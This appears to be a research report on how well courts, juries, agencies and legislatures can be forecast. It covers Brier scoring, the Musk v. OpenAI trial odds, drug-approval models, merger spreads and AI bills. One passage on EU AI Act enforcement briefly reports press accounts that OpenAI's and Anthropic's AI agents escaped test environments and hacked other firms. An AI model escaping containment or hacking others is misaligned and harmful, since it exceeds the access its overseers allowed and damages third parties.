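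The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events, so a forecaster of damages has to split the question into yes-or-no parts. For example, a forecaster could give a 50% chance that the plaintiff wins and a 30% chance that the award exceeds $10 million if the plaintiff wins. The chance of an award that large is then 15%. Forecasting only the winner leaves out the size of the award, which may matter most to a company's finances.

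### Mock and simulated juries

Trial lawyers sometimes test a case on a mock jury, a group recruited to resemble the real one, which hears a shortened version of the evidence and then deliberates. Experiments with volunteers suggest that this should predict blame better than dollar amounts. In research by Cass Sunstein and others, cited by Kiser and colleagues, participants largely agreed on whether a defendant deserved punishment but had no consensus on how many dollars that required. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found more consistency in data on real verdicts from 1992 to 2001, in which the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages varied only a little over time and between judges and juries.

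A few mock juries are a small sample, even if they match the real jury well. If the true chance of a plaintiff win is 50%, three mock juries will all side with the plaintiff one time in eight. After three such wins, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 80%. The lawyer who pays for the exercise may also present the other side's case too weakly, for the same reasons that the law students leaned towards their own side.

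The accuracy of mock juries is hard to measure because law firms usually keep the results private and many of the cases later settle, leaving no real verdict for comparison. A fair test would record the mock verdicts before trial and count settled cases separately.

Language models can play the jurors at much lower cost, which solves the problem of small samples but not bias. If a model leans 15 points too far towards plaintiffs, running it 1,000 times will measure that bias precisely without bringing the forecast any closer to the real jury. Tests on past verdicts can also suffer from the leaks that affect AI forecasts of court rulings. The minimum standard is to make forecasts before the verdicts and compare them with the base rate for each type of case. An accuracy of 64% would be no improvement on the base rate in a set of cases like those in California.

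### The price of a Musk win

There is a record of forecasts for *Musk v. OpenAI*, a jury trial about an AI company. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a nonprofit and later sued it, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, saying that OpenAI had abandoned that model. *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI* (Pattnaik, 2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the fraud claims before trial but let two others go to a jury. One was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for a particular charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly profited at Musk's expense.

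In January 2026 the court unsealed documents suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had considered a for-profit model earlier than they had said publicly. Kalshi's odds of a Musk win rose to 57%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Kalshi Odds Surge for Elon Musk in OpenAI Lawsuit*. They were 68% by 17 January, after briefly reaching 72% (Miller 2026, *Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?* puts the odds at 67.3% in January and 35.9% after Musk finished testifying.

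The jury rejected the suit on 18 May, so the Brier score is again the price squared.

| Stage in 2026 | Price of a Musk win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| January, after the court unsealed documents | 67% | 0.45 |
| 26 April, two days before the trial | 45% | 0.20 |
| 28 April, first day of Musk's testimony | 53.5% | 0.29 |
| After Musk's testimony | 36% | 0.13 |
| 15 May, after closing arguments | 21% | 0.04 |

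The 53.5% comes from Kalshi's own news site, where Gallagher reported that the price had dropped about eight points within hours that Tuesday. The other prices are from news reports and market trackers. AllMind AI's *Elon Musk's odds of winning lawsuit against OpenAI are slim* also gives 36%, down from nearly 60% a week earlier. The last price, 21%, is from Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated market reports. Another Octagon report gives the same figure but also lists 40% to 42% for the next day, which is probably an older price.

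The price became much more accurate during the trial. In the tariff case nearly all the improvement came during one hearing, but a trial gives traders new evidence every day until the jury begins deliberating. Less money was traded than in the tariff contract, about $890,000 by early May according to the newsletter Briefs. It reports the economist Eric Zitzewitz's explanation that traders flock to markets about to settle.

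The January price looks bad in hindsight, but one verdict can't show that it was unreasonable. The 7 Oracles, a betting newsletter, also guessed wrong about the jurors' sympathies. It expected fear of out-of-control AI to matter more to them than Musk's ties to President Trump, and guessed that Musk would win because of public feeling.

### What Musk had to prove

The documents that raised the price in January were about whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge thought that part of the case was strong enough to go to trial, and said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure (Improve the News). But Musk could still lose the case even if he proved that OpenAI had broken its promises.

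One obstacle was the statute of limitations, the deadline for filing a lawsuit. According to Octagon AI, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably direct a verdict for the defendants if the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Such a finding would end the case without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. People who followed the story through the unsealed notes and the testimony about Altman could easily have given the deadline too little weight.

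The outcome was also harder to forecast because the nine-person jury was advisory. In US federal courts, a judge can seat a jury for advice on claims that carry no right to a jury trial, but the judge makes the final decision. A forecaster had to predict both the jury's verdict and whether the judge would follow it.

A plaintiff can have a good case and still be likely to lose, because he must win at every step. Suppose Musk had a 60% chance of proving the broken promise, a 50% chance of showing that he had sued in time, and a 90% chance that the judge would accept a jury finding in his favour. If the three are independent, his overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 27%. Considering only the first step would have given 60%, which is close to the price when the trial opened.

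Capital Brief reported that legal experts were also sceptical of Musk's case by the end, though they were watching the same trial as the traders.

### What counted as a Musk win

The contract's basic rule, reproduced in Solflare's *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?*, was that it would pay if the federal district court sided with Musk before 1 January 2027. According to The 7 Oracles, the fine print also counted a publicly disclosed settlement before the verdict as a yes. If so, even a modest settlement would have paid out as a Musk win.

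Such a rule can have a large effect. In early May, Mantic, a forecasting site, gave a 45% chance of a complete win for the defence and a 27% chance of a settlement. The remaining 28% was mainly the chance that Musk would win on at least one claim. At those probabilities, a contract that counts a settlement as yes is worth 55 cents, and one that counts it as no is worth 28 cents. If the case does not settle, the chance that Musk wins something is 28/73, or about 38%.

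Part of the fall in the price during the trial may have happened because every day without a deal made a settlement before the verdict less likely. On Mantic's numbers, ruling out a settlement would take the price from 55% to 38% even if nobody had changed their mind about the evidence. The Brier score of 0.45 in January likewise measures a forecast of "Musk wins or the parties settle", and traders probably gave a lower probability to Musk winning a verdict.

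News about a settlement could have moved the price in either direction. Briefs reported that Musk had texted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a deal just before the trial, and treated this as a reason for traders to doubt him. But the text also made a payout through settlement look more likely. Octagon AI reported that the price jumped from 38% to 48% on 4 May but could not identify a cause. Traders may have been reacting to the chance of a deal, since Mantic took a court filing from that day as evidence that Musk's side had considered settling.

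The rule covers only the district court, so an appeal would not change the contract's outcome. It could change the lawsuit's outcome, though, so anyone using the price to plan around OpenAI's future structure would also need to forecast the appeal.

Polymarket ran its own contract on the case, with different rules, which are listed in Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* If the case ended without a settlement, the first test was whether Musk received a larger net award of money than the defendants, excluding legal fees. But Musk wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the company's restructuring to be reversed. A judgment granting all of this might therefore have failed the first test, since none of the money would have gone to him.

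## How well can agency decisions be forecast?

Unlike a jury, which disbands after one case, an agency may decide the same kind of question for decades. Drug regulators and antitrust authorities have each dealt with thousands of similar cases, so forecasters can calculate base rates and test models on them, but AI regulators have made very few decisions so far.

### Drug approvals

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before it asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. Phase 3 is usually the most expensive, so a forecast is especially valuable at the end of phase 2. Researchers count each drug-disease pair separately, because a regulator may approve a drug for one disease but not another.

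In *Predicting drug approvals* (2021), Siah, Kelley and colleagues collected 6,901 pairs of a drug and a condition it was tested for, all with phase 2 trials that ended between 1999 and early 2019. Regulators in at least one country approved 796 of them, or 11.5%. Always predicting failure would have been right 88% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Researchers instead use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved drug above a randomly chosen failed one.

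In 2019, Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong published the best-known model for predicting drug approvals, using data on more than 6,000 drugs and nearly 20,000 trials. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 when forecasting from phase 2 and 0.81 from phase 3. The most useful inputs included the trial's result, enrollment and duration, whether regulators had already approved the drug for another use, and the company's track record.

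The drug company Novartis then held an internal contest to beat this model. More than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models, trained on pairs whose outcome was known before 2016 and tested on 1,998 pairs decided later. The 2019 model, retrained on the same data, again scored 0.78. The winning team scored 0.88 and the runner-up 0.84. The winners found that drugs whose phase 2 trials had enrolled more patients than usual for the disease were more likely to succeed. A company may run a bigger trial when it already expects a drug to succeed, so the model's predictions may partly reflect the company's own forecast.

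Some of the improvement probably would not carry over to real decisions. The data include only drugs whose fate was known by early 2019. A company can drop a drug soon after a bad trial, but approval takes years, so nearly all the recently tested drugs in the data are failures. The winning team therefore gave no drug with a trial after 2018 more than a 10% chance of approval. This cap was sensible in the contest, but it could badly understate the chance of eventual approval, which is what a company wants to know when deciding whether to pay for phase 3.

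The teams could also see their scores on half of the test data while improving their models. Siah and colleagues found little sign that this had inflated the results, because those scores closely matched the final ones. But the final scores included the same half, so some agreement was guaranteed.

Regulators approved 12.4% of the pairs in the training data but 9.3% of those in the test data, so a forecaster who relied on the older base rate would have overestimated the chance of approval by a third.

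Most of these forecasts also did not concern an FDA decision. The contest counted a drug as a failure if its maker suspended or abandoned it, which usually happened before the maker applied for FDA approval. The FDA approves most of the applications it receives, so the base rate for its own decisions is far above 11.5%, and the phase 2 figure is too low a starting point for forecasting a pending application.

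Later work uses other kinds of information. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* groups scientific papers by their citation links and connects the groups to drugs approved from 2012 to 2017. For each past year it uses only the citations that existed then, which guards against data leakage. *DrugReasoner* fine-tunes a small Llama language model to compare a molecule with the most similar approved and unapproved ones. The model outputs only "approved" or "unapproved", so nobody can check its calibration, and a company deciding whether a trial is worth the cost needs a probability.

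### What a share price implies about a merger

When one company offers to buy another that is listed on a stock exchange, investors produce a forecast without being asked for one. Suppose the target's shares trade at $100, a buyer offers $130 in cash, and the shares rise to $124. If the deal closes, each share brings in $130. If it fails, the price presumably falls back to about $100. With p as the probability that the deal closes, the price should be

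124 = p × 130 + (1 − p) × 100

which gives p = (124 − 100) / (130 − 100), or 80%. The wider the gap between the share price and the offer, the lower the implied probability.

Two of the numbers in that calculation are less certain than they look. Nobody knows what price the shares would trade at if the deal failed, and the $130 the buyer will pay later is worth less than $130 today.

| Assumption | Implied probability that the deal closes |
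|---|---|
| Shares would fall to $100 | 80% |
| Shares would fall to $90 | 85% |
| Shares would fall to $110 | 70% |
| Shares would fall to $100, and the deal takes a year at 4% interest | 96% |

The last row matters for mergers that face a long antitrust review, because much of the gap may be payment for waiting.

*Merger Options and Risk Arbitrage* (Van Tassel, 2016) tested how well this signal forecasts outcomes. In its sample of 3,836 deals from 1996 to 2012, 19% failed, and other studies found failure rates of 21% to 25%. In cash deals, the probability implied by the share price explained 14% of the variation in outcomes. If 22% of deals fail, forecasting a 22% chance of failure for every deal gives a Brier score of about 0.17, and explaining 14% of the variation lowers that slightly, to about 0.15.

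Adding the prices of options on the target's shares raised the figure to 34%, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.11. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and it costs more when the share price could move a lot. If a cash deal is almost certain to close, the target's shares hardly move, because they will soon turn into a fixed sum, so options on them become cheap. Investors can therefore learn something from option prices that they can't learn from the share price alone. These scores come from regressions fitted to the deals' actual outcomes, so forecasts made in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

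Van Tassel also found that deals closed more often than these prices implied. Deals tend to fail when the economy is weak and investors can least afford the loss, so investors pay less for the shares than the odds alone would justify. Event contract prices could be distorted in the same way if traders wanted to be paid for taking on risk, but most event contracts are too small for this to matter much.

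One investment firm used machine learning and found that the gap carried no information most of the time, according to *Machines say*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. This may still be compatible with Van Tassel's result. Most deals have a small gap and are completed, so the gap may be useful only for the few deals where it is large.

None of these numbers is the probability of regulatory approval, because a deal can also fail if shareholders reject it or if the buyer cannot raise the money or finds a problem in the target's accounts. If the implied probability that the deal closes is 80%, and there is a 95% chance that nothing other than the regulator would stop it, the chance of approval is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, assuming the two risks are independent. The method also needs a target with publicly traded shares, and many AI startups have none.

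### How often agencies meet their own timetables

Forecasting a regulation often means predicting whether and when it will appear. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before issuing a final rule. Twice a year the government publishes the Unified Agenda, which lists the rules that agencies are preparing and the dates when they expect to propose and finalize them.

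Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, checked the dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated for its Clean Air Act rules in the seven agendas from October 1989 to October 1992. The EPA missed 86% of its dates for publishing proposals, by almost five months on average. It missed its dates for final rules by nearly four months on average, although a rule at that stage should be easier to predict. It revised more than 80% of its estimates, and the new dates were on average almost six months later than the old ones.

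Congress had set deadlines for 44% of the rules, but the EPA postponed and missed those dates about as often as the dates for the other rules.

If an agency with a record like this says it will publish a proposal in June, the chance that it does so by the end of June is closer to 14% than to 90%, and November is a better central guess. The average delay excludes rules that are never published, so a forecaster must separately estimate the chance that the agency abandons the rule.

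The figures are more than thirty years old and cover one office, which was also coping with a large new law that Congress passed in 1990. An agency told to regulate AI for the first time could easily be in the same position.

The agenda also comes out late. The law sets publication for April and October, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* lists publication dates that are months later. The autumn editions for 2020 to 2023 all came out the following year, the last of them on 9 February 2024. Under the Obama administration, agencies could also put rules in a "pending" category hidden from the public, so a rule's absence from the published agenda was weak evidence that nobody was working on it. The Trump administration made that category public in 2017.

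### One agency, two proposals

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, recently gave forecasters a good test. A 2010 law lets it ban event contracts that involve activities such as war, terrorism or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June 2024 it proposed a rule that would have specified which kinds of contract fell into that group.

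President Trump took office in January 2025. That May the CFTC dropped its appeal of a ruling in favor of Kalshi, which had challenged the agency's ban on its election contracts. In February 2026 the agency withdrew the 2024 proposal, saying it wanted to reconsider in light of state regulation and lawsuits over its authority (Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm's summary).

The CFTC then asked for public views in an advance notice on 16 March, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, and issued a new proposal on 10 June. Comments closed on 27 July, and the CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The new proposal became final in 177 days, whereas the old one was still not final after about twenty months.

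The two proposals covered the same regulation but favored different approaches. The June proposal, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), argues that a contract on a listed activity is not automatically against the public interest and that the agency must separately show that it is. It also argues that the agency's reasoning for banning some political contracts in 2012 was wrong.

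In June 2024, someone might have asked whether the CFTC would finalise its proposed rule on event contracts by the end of 2026, or whether it would finalise any rule by then on which event contracts are against the public interest. The first question resolved no and the second resolved yes. A forecaster who gave both a 70% chance, because agencies usually finish what they start, would have received Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.09 respectively. Someone planning around the second answer could still have been badly wrong about what the rule would contain.

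### Why a change of administration breaks base rates

A base rate is useful if the next case comes from much the same process as the past ones. A new president changes that process by replacing the people who run the agencies, often with people who opposed the rules those agencies were writing. Recent presidents who took over from the other party have also told agencies on their first day to freeze unfinished rules. A proposal's chance of becoming law can therefore fall sharply even if the proposal itself has not changed.

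Suppose agencies finalise 80% of their proposals when the same party keeps the White House and 30% when it loses, and that each happens half the time. The historical average is 55%, which is 25 points off either way. Always forecasting 55% would give a Brier score of about 0.25, roughly the same as always forecasting 50%. Someone who waited for the election and then forecast 80% or 30% would score about 0.19. Before the election, giving both conditional forecasts and the chance of each election result is more useful than giving the average.

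Real data exist to replace these invented numbers. O'Connell (2007) built a dataset from Unified Agenda reports from 1983 to 2003, which covers two changes of party in the White House, in 1993 and 2001. That is still only two transitions, however many thousands of rules they affected, because rules caught in the same transition are not independent.

Forecasters can also look for earlier signs. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, nine months before it withdrew its 2024 proposal. An agency that has stopped defending its view in court is unlikely to write the same view into a rule, so forecasters should have given a final rule like the 2024 proposal a very low probability from then on.

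Some agency decisions are less sensitive to politics. FDA staff judge most drugs against scientific standards that change slowly, and companies push for answers on mergers and drug applications. New AI regulation depends much more on who is in charge.

### Forecasting decisions about AI companies

By 6 December 2026, three government actions affecting AI companies had each partly resolved.

| Action | Resolved | Still open | Nearest base rate |
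|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips | In force since 19 November | Whether the government changes or withdraws it | One earlier chip rule, withdrawn under a new president |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | The agency has demanded documents and testimony | A lawsuit, a settlement or no action | None that outsiders can calculate |
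| European Commission inquiry into the same companies | The Commission has asked questions and received replies | Formal proceedings, then any fine | Cases under another EU law, the Digital Services Act |

The chip rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect without a prior proposal and comment period. There was no proposal stage to watch, so the EPA's record of missed dates is little help in forecasting the rule. Forecasters would have had to rely on leaks, officials' speeches and the behaviour of chip companies.

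The new rule may not last, judging by the closest precedent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule. But that reversal followed a change of president. The administration that wrote the new rule is due to stay in office until January 2029, so a forecast for the next two years should give the precedent much less weight.

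In June 2026, a Manifold market on a broader question gave a 35% chance that the United States would pass a law or publish a final agency rule specifically regulating the most capable AI models, meaning those with advanced hacking or biological abilities, between 16 June and the end of the year. The chip rule probably doesn't count, because it regulates access to chips. The question stays open until 31 December, but the chance falls as time passes without a qualifying law or rule. If the 35% was spread evenly over the period and nothing had qualified by 5 December, about 6% would be left. An agency starting from nothing in June would also have had to move almost as fast as the CFTC to publish a final rule in time, unless it skipped the proposal stage.

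The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A forecasting question on whether the FTC would open an inquiry has therefore resolved, but one on whether it will sue either company is still open.

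The obvious base rate is the share of FTC investigations that end in a lawsuit or settlement, but it is hard to measure because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential and can drop one without announcing it. Suppose it opens 100 investigations, acts in 30, and the public hears about those 30 and only 10 of the others. The public record would show action in 75% of cases (30 of 40), when the true rate was 30%. This is another selection effect, and it pushes forecasts of enforcement up. These two inquiries are also unusual because the public knows about them while they are still open.

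### The first test of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's case is better documented, but after four months of enforcement it has no track record from which to calculate a base rate. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

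*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers such testing, since it exempts some research. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

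"As early as December" is a timetable, and agencies often miss timetables. The EPA's record would suggest a low chance that the Commission acts by the end of December. The actual chance is probably higher, because the reports came out only days or weeks before the date, while the EPA often made its estimates many months ahead. But a forecaster should still put a good deal of the probability in 2027.

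Manifold's market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63% chance in May 2026 that a European authority would take formal action against a leading AI developer by the end of the year. Very few people had traded on it, so the price probably reflected the views of a handful of users. A formal investigation, a fine or a binding order would resolve it yes, as would a formal request for information that the authority announces publicly. The market should therefore resolve yes without any investigation if the questions the Commission sent in the autumn were formal and the Commission announced them. If they were informal, or became public only through the press, the market should stay open until 31 December. The 63% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.14 if the market resolved yes and 0.40 if it resolved no.

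Newspaper headlines make this harder. In October, several newspapers announced that the EU was investigating the two companies, two months before anyone expected formal proceedings. The European Commission has written rules for opening and closing proceedings against AI providers, so a well-written forecasting question would ask whether it had opened proceedings under those rules.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points to the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, as a guide to what happens after that. The Commission enforces both laws itself instead of leaving enforcement to national regulators. The main duties on the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it €120 million two years later.

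That precedent suggests the Commission may open a case quickly but take much longer to finish it. If it opened proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI in December 2026 and took as long as it did with X, a fine would come around the end of 2028. One case is too few for a reliable average, and the legal dispute over research could end the new case earlier. Politics is less likely to change the timing than in Washington, because the current Commission's term runs until late 2029.

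### When the announcement is not the decision

Officials sometimes announce a decision in broader terms than the legal order that follows. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and that no contractor doing business with the US military could have any commercial activity with the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that this sounded devastating because Anthropic trains and runs its models largely in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts. Anthropic gave a different account of what the designation would mean.

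A contract on whether the Pentagon would use the label could have paid out on either version. Anthropic and its lenders mainly needed to know whether its cloud suppliers would have to drop it. A forecaster would need to predict separately what the written order covers, whether a court blocks it, and whether the suppliers stop doing business with the company anyway.

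## How have forecasts of AI laws turned out?

Forecasts about legislation are easier to score than forecasts about most agency decisions, because a bill either becomes law by a known deadline or fails. Of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015, only 2,513 (3.6%) became law, according to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017).

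The share of measures that make it through Congress has fallen. The bill tracker LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 10,964 measures introduced in the Congress of 2009–2010, of which 311 (2.8%) were completed, and 19,315 in that of 2023–2024, of which 275 (1.4%) were completed. These counts appear to include resolutions, most of which cannot become law, so they are not directly comparable with Nay's.

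*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that state legislators propose over 100,000 bills a year and enact more than 30% of them on average. A typical state bill is therefore roughly ten times as likely to pass as a federal one.

Counting bills also misses much of what Congress enacts, because Congress packs unrelated measures into a few very large bills. The Fulcrum gives the example of the annual defence act of December 2025, which ran to 1,259 pages. An AI bill that fails on its own can become law as a few pages of an act like that. A forecasting question on whether the named bill would pass would then resolve no, even though its policy had become law.

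### What models add to the base rate

Nay trained a model on past Congresses, used it to forecast every bill in the next one, and repeated this through the Congress that ended in January 2015. The model scored the wording of each sentence in a bill and combined these scores with facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party.

Forecasting the base rate for every bill would have produced a Brier score of 0.035. The model scored 0.029 (about 17% better) using only information available when a bill was introduced, and 0.021 (about 40% better) using the bill's latest text.

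Scores this low are normal for rare events. If the model was well calibrated, a score of 0.029 means it gave the bills that later became law an average chance of about 20%, and the others about 3%. With the latest text, the average for the successful bills was about 40%. Even a good model therefore gives most of the bills that will pass less than an even chance. Part of the gain from using the latest text may come from the fact that a bill was amended, since Congress rarely amends a bill it is going to ignore.

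Most bills die in committee, where a small group of members decides whether a bill goes any further. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson predicted survival from the sponsor and the committee, and found that adding the bill's content significantly reduced errors. Eidelman and colleagues used the text of over a million state bills, along with facts about the legislators, to predict which would reach a debate or vote by the full chamber. Their models were on average 18% more accurate than baselines specific to each state.

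Language models are harder to test on past bills because they may have seen the outcomes in their training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economic research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether each of 10,000 randomly chosen bills would pass the House or the Senate. The prompt included the bill's number, which would make it easier for a model to recall the outcome.

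None of these studies reports separate results for AI bills. The evidence on forecasts of AI bills comes mostly from forecasting platforms, where the odds are often based on the predictions of a few dozen people.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made the largest AI developers adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, such as the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. Newsom said on 17 September that he had not yet decided, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024).

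By 20 September, 35 traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and neither at 6%. The bill would have become law if Newsom did neither, so its total chance of becoming law was 23%. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.05.

Traders put the odds of a veto far above the base rate. In an online discussion titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, the first poster put the usual veto rate at about 15% and asked why the odds were so much higher. One respondent estimated the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%. They cited Newsom's national ambitions and public opposition to the bill from Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat in Congress. One participant believed that Pelosi had never before publicly opposed a California Democrat's state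 bill.

To get from 15% to 77%, a forecaster has to believe that such opposition is about 19 times as common among bills that governors veto as among bills they sign. That is a strong claim, but the opposition was unusual enough to make it plausible. A forecaster who kept to the 15% base rate would have scored 0.72.

A market's price may also differ from what its traders believe. The participant in the discussion who estimated 60% had bet on a veto largely as an "emotional hedge" against being disappointed by one, and would otherwise have bet much less. Bets like that can shift the odds when a market has only a few dozen traders.

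Polymarket's contract on the bill drew more money, with 519 traders and $554,000 in volume according to Struct, a site that tracks trading on the exchange. But the trades Struct lists were all made at 99.8 cents or more for "no", or the equivalent price for "yes", when the outcome was nearly certain. They can't show whether real-money traders forecast better than Manifold's play-money traders.

Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of a Metaculus question, required the governor to sign the bill. On a strict reading, the answer would have been no if Newsom had let it become law unsigned. The odds should therefore have been near 17%, the chance that he would sign, but they were 23%, the chance that the bill would become law with or without his signature.

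### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must concern the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decides whether they do.

Many insiders, including Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance, predicted that the proposed federal ban on state AI laws would not survive, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. On 21 June 2025, the Senate parliamentarian let it stay in the bill (Hendrix (2025), *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*). A lobbyist who opposed the ban told Obsolete that calling this "shocking" would be an understatement. On 1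 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

The insiders were right that the ban would fail, but the parliamentarian, whom many people were counting on to block it, let it through. Suppose a forecaster in early June gave the ban a 20% chance of getting past the parliamentarian and, if it did, a 50% chance of getting past the senators. The overall chance was 10% and should have risen to 50% after the ruling. Because the ban failed, the first forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.25 (lower is better), although both came from the same reasoning.

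At least one trader treated the parliamentarian's ruling as decisive. In a comment on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, which had 61 traders, this trader argued that the provision could pass only if the Senate overruled the parliamentarian and in effect ended the filibuster, the practice that lets a minority block most bills. The ruling removed that obstacle, so anyone who had bet on this reasoning alone had to reconsider their forecast.

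The saved copies of the main questions contain no dated odds from before the vote. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows 3%, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows 0.1%, but both figures date from after senators removed the ban. Because the result was already known, scoring these figures as forecasts would make the platforms look far more accurate than the evidence supports. Metaculus opened its question only the day before the vote, with 19 forecasters.

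The question writers also had trouble keeping up with the bill. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) attracted 100 traders. After the Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, the market's creator had to add rules in June. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count as a ban, but one of $40 billion might. Senators later cut the period from ten years to five. If that version had passed, a market on a ten-year ban could have resolved differently from one on a ban of at least five years.

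MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported in September that a federal ban on state AI laws was being considered again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors. The order did not cancel any state law, and it would not have counted in a forecasting question about Congress. In March 2026, 13 traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 24% chance that Congress would override at least some state AI laws by that date.

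### State laws that passed

In 2025 Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill that requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It was one of 11 AI-related bills that California lawmakers sent to Newsom that year, while MultiState was tracking 1,093 such bills across the country.

The Manifold market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% in January 2025, with 10 traders, and at 47% in June, with 12. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* rated SB 53 more likely to be signed than its predecessor because it required only transparency, followed the recommendations of Newsom's working group and had Anthropic's support. The newsletter gave no probability, so its forecast can't be scored. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according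 to the privacy group EPIC.

New York also passed an AI safety law, though Manifold traders had put the chance of such a bill at 25% in January 2025 and 24% in June. The legislature passed the RAISE Act that June with strong support from both parties, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The act requires developers of powerful models to manage safety risks. If the New York question used the same rules as the California one, these forecasts scored 0.56 and 0.58, worse than always forecasting 50%.

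### Federal AI regulation

Forecasters doubted that Congress would regulate AI in 2025, and they were right. In early December 2025, the consensus on the research organisation RAND's crowd forecasting site was a 1% chance that a law substantively regulating AI would be in place before 2026, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. One participant had given 5% in July, and Metaculus gave 5% on a similar question. Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill that year resolved no, according to the market tracker Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

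The odds for 2026 were higher and less steady. Polymarket's odds of a federal AI safety bill were 30% on 11 May (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*). By 30 May the price had fallen to 13 cents, or odds of about 13%, with about $99,000 traded since November 2025 (Miller, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, 2026). News may explain some of that fall. But Orrery listed only $1,900 of liquidity, the money readily available to trade against, so one modest order could have moved the price a long way.

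Manifold's market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was broader, since an executive order would also count. It was at 26% in May 2026, with 34 traders. A separate Manifold market on the same question was at 37% in January, with three traders.

### The forecasts and the results

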